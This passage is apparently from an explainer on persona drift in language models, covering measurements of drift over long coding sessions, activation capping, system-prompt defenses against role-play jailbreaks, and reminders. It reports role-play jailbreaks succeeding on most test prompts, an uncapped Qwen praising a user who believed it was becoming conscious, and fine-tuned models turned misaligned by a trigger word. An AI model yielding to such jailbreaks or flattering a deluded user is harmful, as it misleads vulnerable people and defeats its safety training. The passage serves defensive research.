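In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the context at 12 points in a real coding session with 1,242 user turns, then asked unrelated questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?" As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant's manner. For 17 of 23 models, the average score was at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the control text.

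Across 57 sessions, the drop was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and shrank slightly after that. Replacing earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, as coding tools do to save space, made almost no difference.

The size of the effect is uncertain because five judge models disagreed about whether there was an average drop across sessions. They agreed more about which models drifted most. The models being judged continued to identify themselves as AI, so the change was mainly in their manner and their willingness to express preferences. The comparison of 23 models used a transcript from Claude, so other companies' models may have been imitating Claude's style from the context.

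### What can developers do?

Lu and colleagues reduced drift with a method they call activation capping. At several layers, they replace the activations h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, h·v is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position they allow. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the model's position is 2, this adds 3 units in the Assistant's direction. If the position is already 7, nothing changes.

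Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on role-play prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The uncapped models gave harmful answers to 65% to 89% of these prompts, so many attempts would still have succeeded with capping. In one test conversation, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious, and the uncapped model called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it responded more cautiously and did not reinforce the delusion. None of the models tested was at the frontier or trained for extended reasoning, and capping requires access to a model's activations.

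Developers could also use the axis during a conversation to warn of harmful answers. In an experiment with different starting roles, the first reply's distance from the Assistant correlated with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn, at 0.39 to 0.52. That leaves most of the variation unexplained. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon leads to more harmful answers. A developer without access to activations could copy the conversation and ask test questions in the copy, as Ding and colleagues did, without affecting the original.

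System prompts are simpler, and one that describes a role can be effective in short exchanges. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, compared a prompt that told the model it was a safe and helpful assistant with one that set it the task of giving safe answers. The table shows the share of safe responses to harmful requests disguised in six known ways:

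| Model | No system prompt | Role prompt | Task prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 52.0% | 90.8% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 98.8% | 93.1% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0% | 94.6% | 96.5% |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5% | 95.5% | 92.7% |

Both prompts helped every model, and the role prompt did better on three of the five. Wang and colleagues report that adding example conversations strengthens the role prompt, but this benefit disappears when the results are averaged over all four datasets. The models were small, so larger ones may respond differently.

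A system prompt may also become less effective as the conversation grows, possibly because models pay less attention to it as other text accumulates. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites several studies that found this decline. An ideal reasoner wouldn't discount evidence just because it came early, but repeating the instructions can help a real model. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the assistant's usual manner in nearly all the models Ding and colleagues tested. Part of the benefit may have little to do with the persona, because a reminder that didn't mention it was just as good at getting models to follow formatting instructions.

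Developers could also use the formula for the crossover point, where examples outweigh the model's prior, to check whether a training change has made the assistant more stable. But the formula describes an average, so a crossover of 40 examples wouldn't make 20 examples safe in every conversation.

Long runs of examples can weaken a model's trained refusals, so limiting context length may reduce the risk. But no fixed length is safe, because a text's effect depends mainly on its content. A single emotional message can move a model further from the Assistant than many turns of routine coding, and a mention of fishing is enough to trigger misaligned behaviour in some fine-tuned models. Models also differ widely. When Ding and colleagues tested newer models in September 2026, Claude Opus 5's score fell by 1.20 points, while GPT-6's hardly changed.
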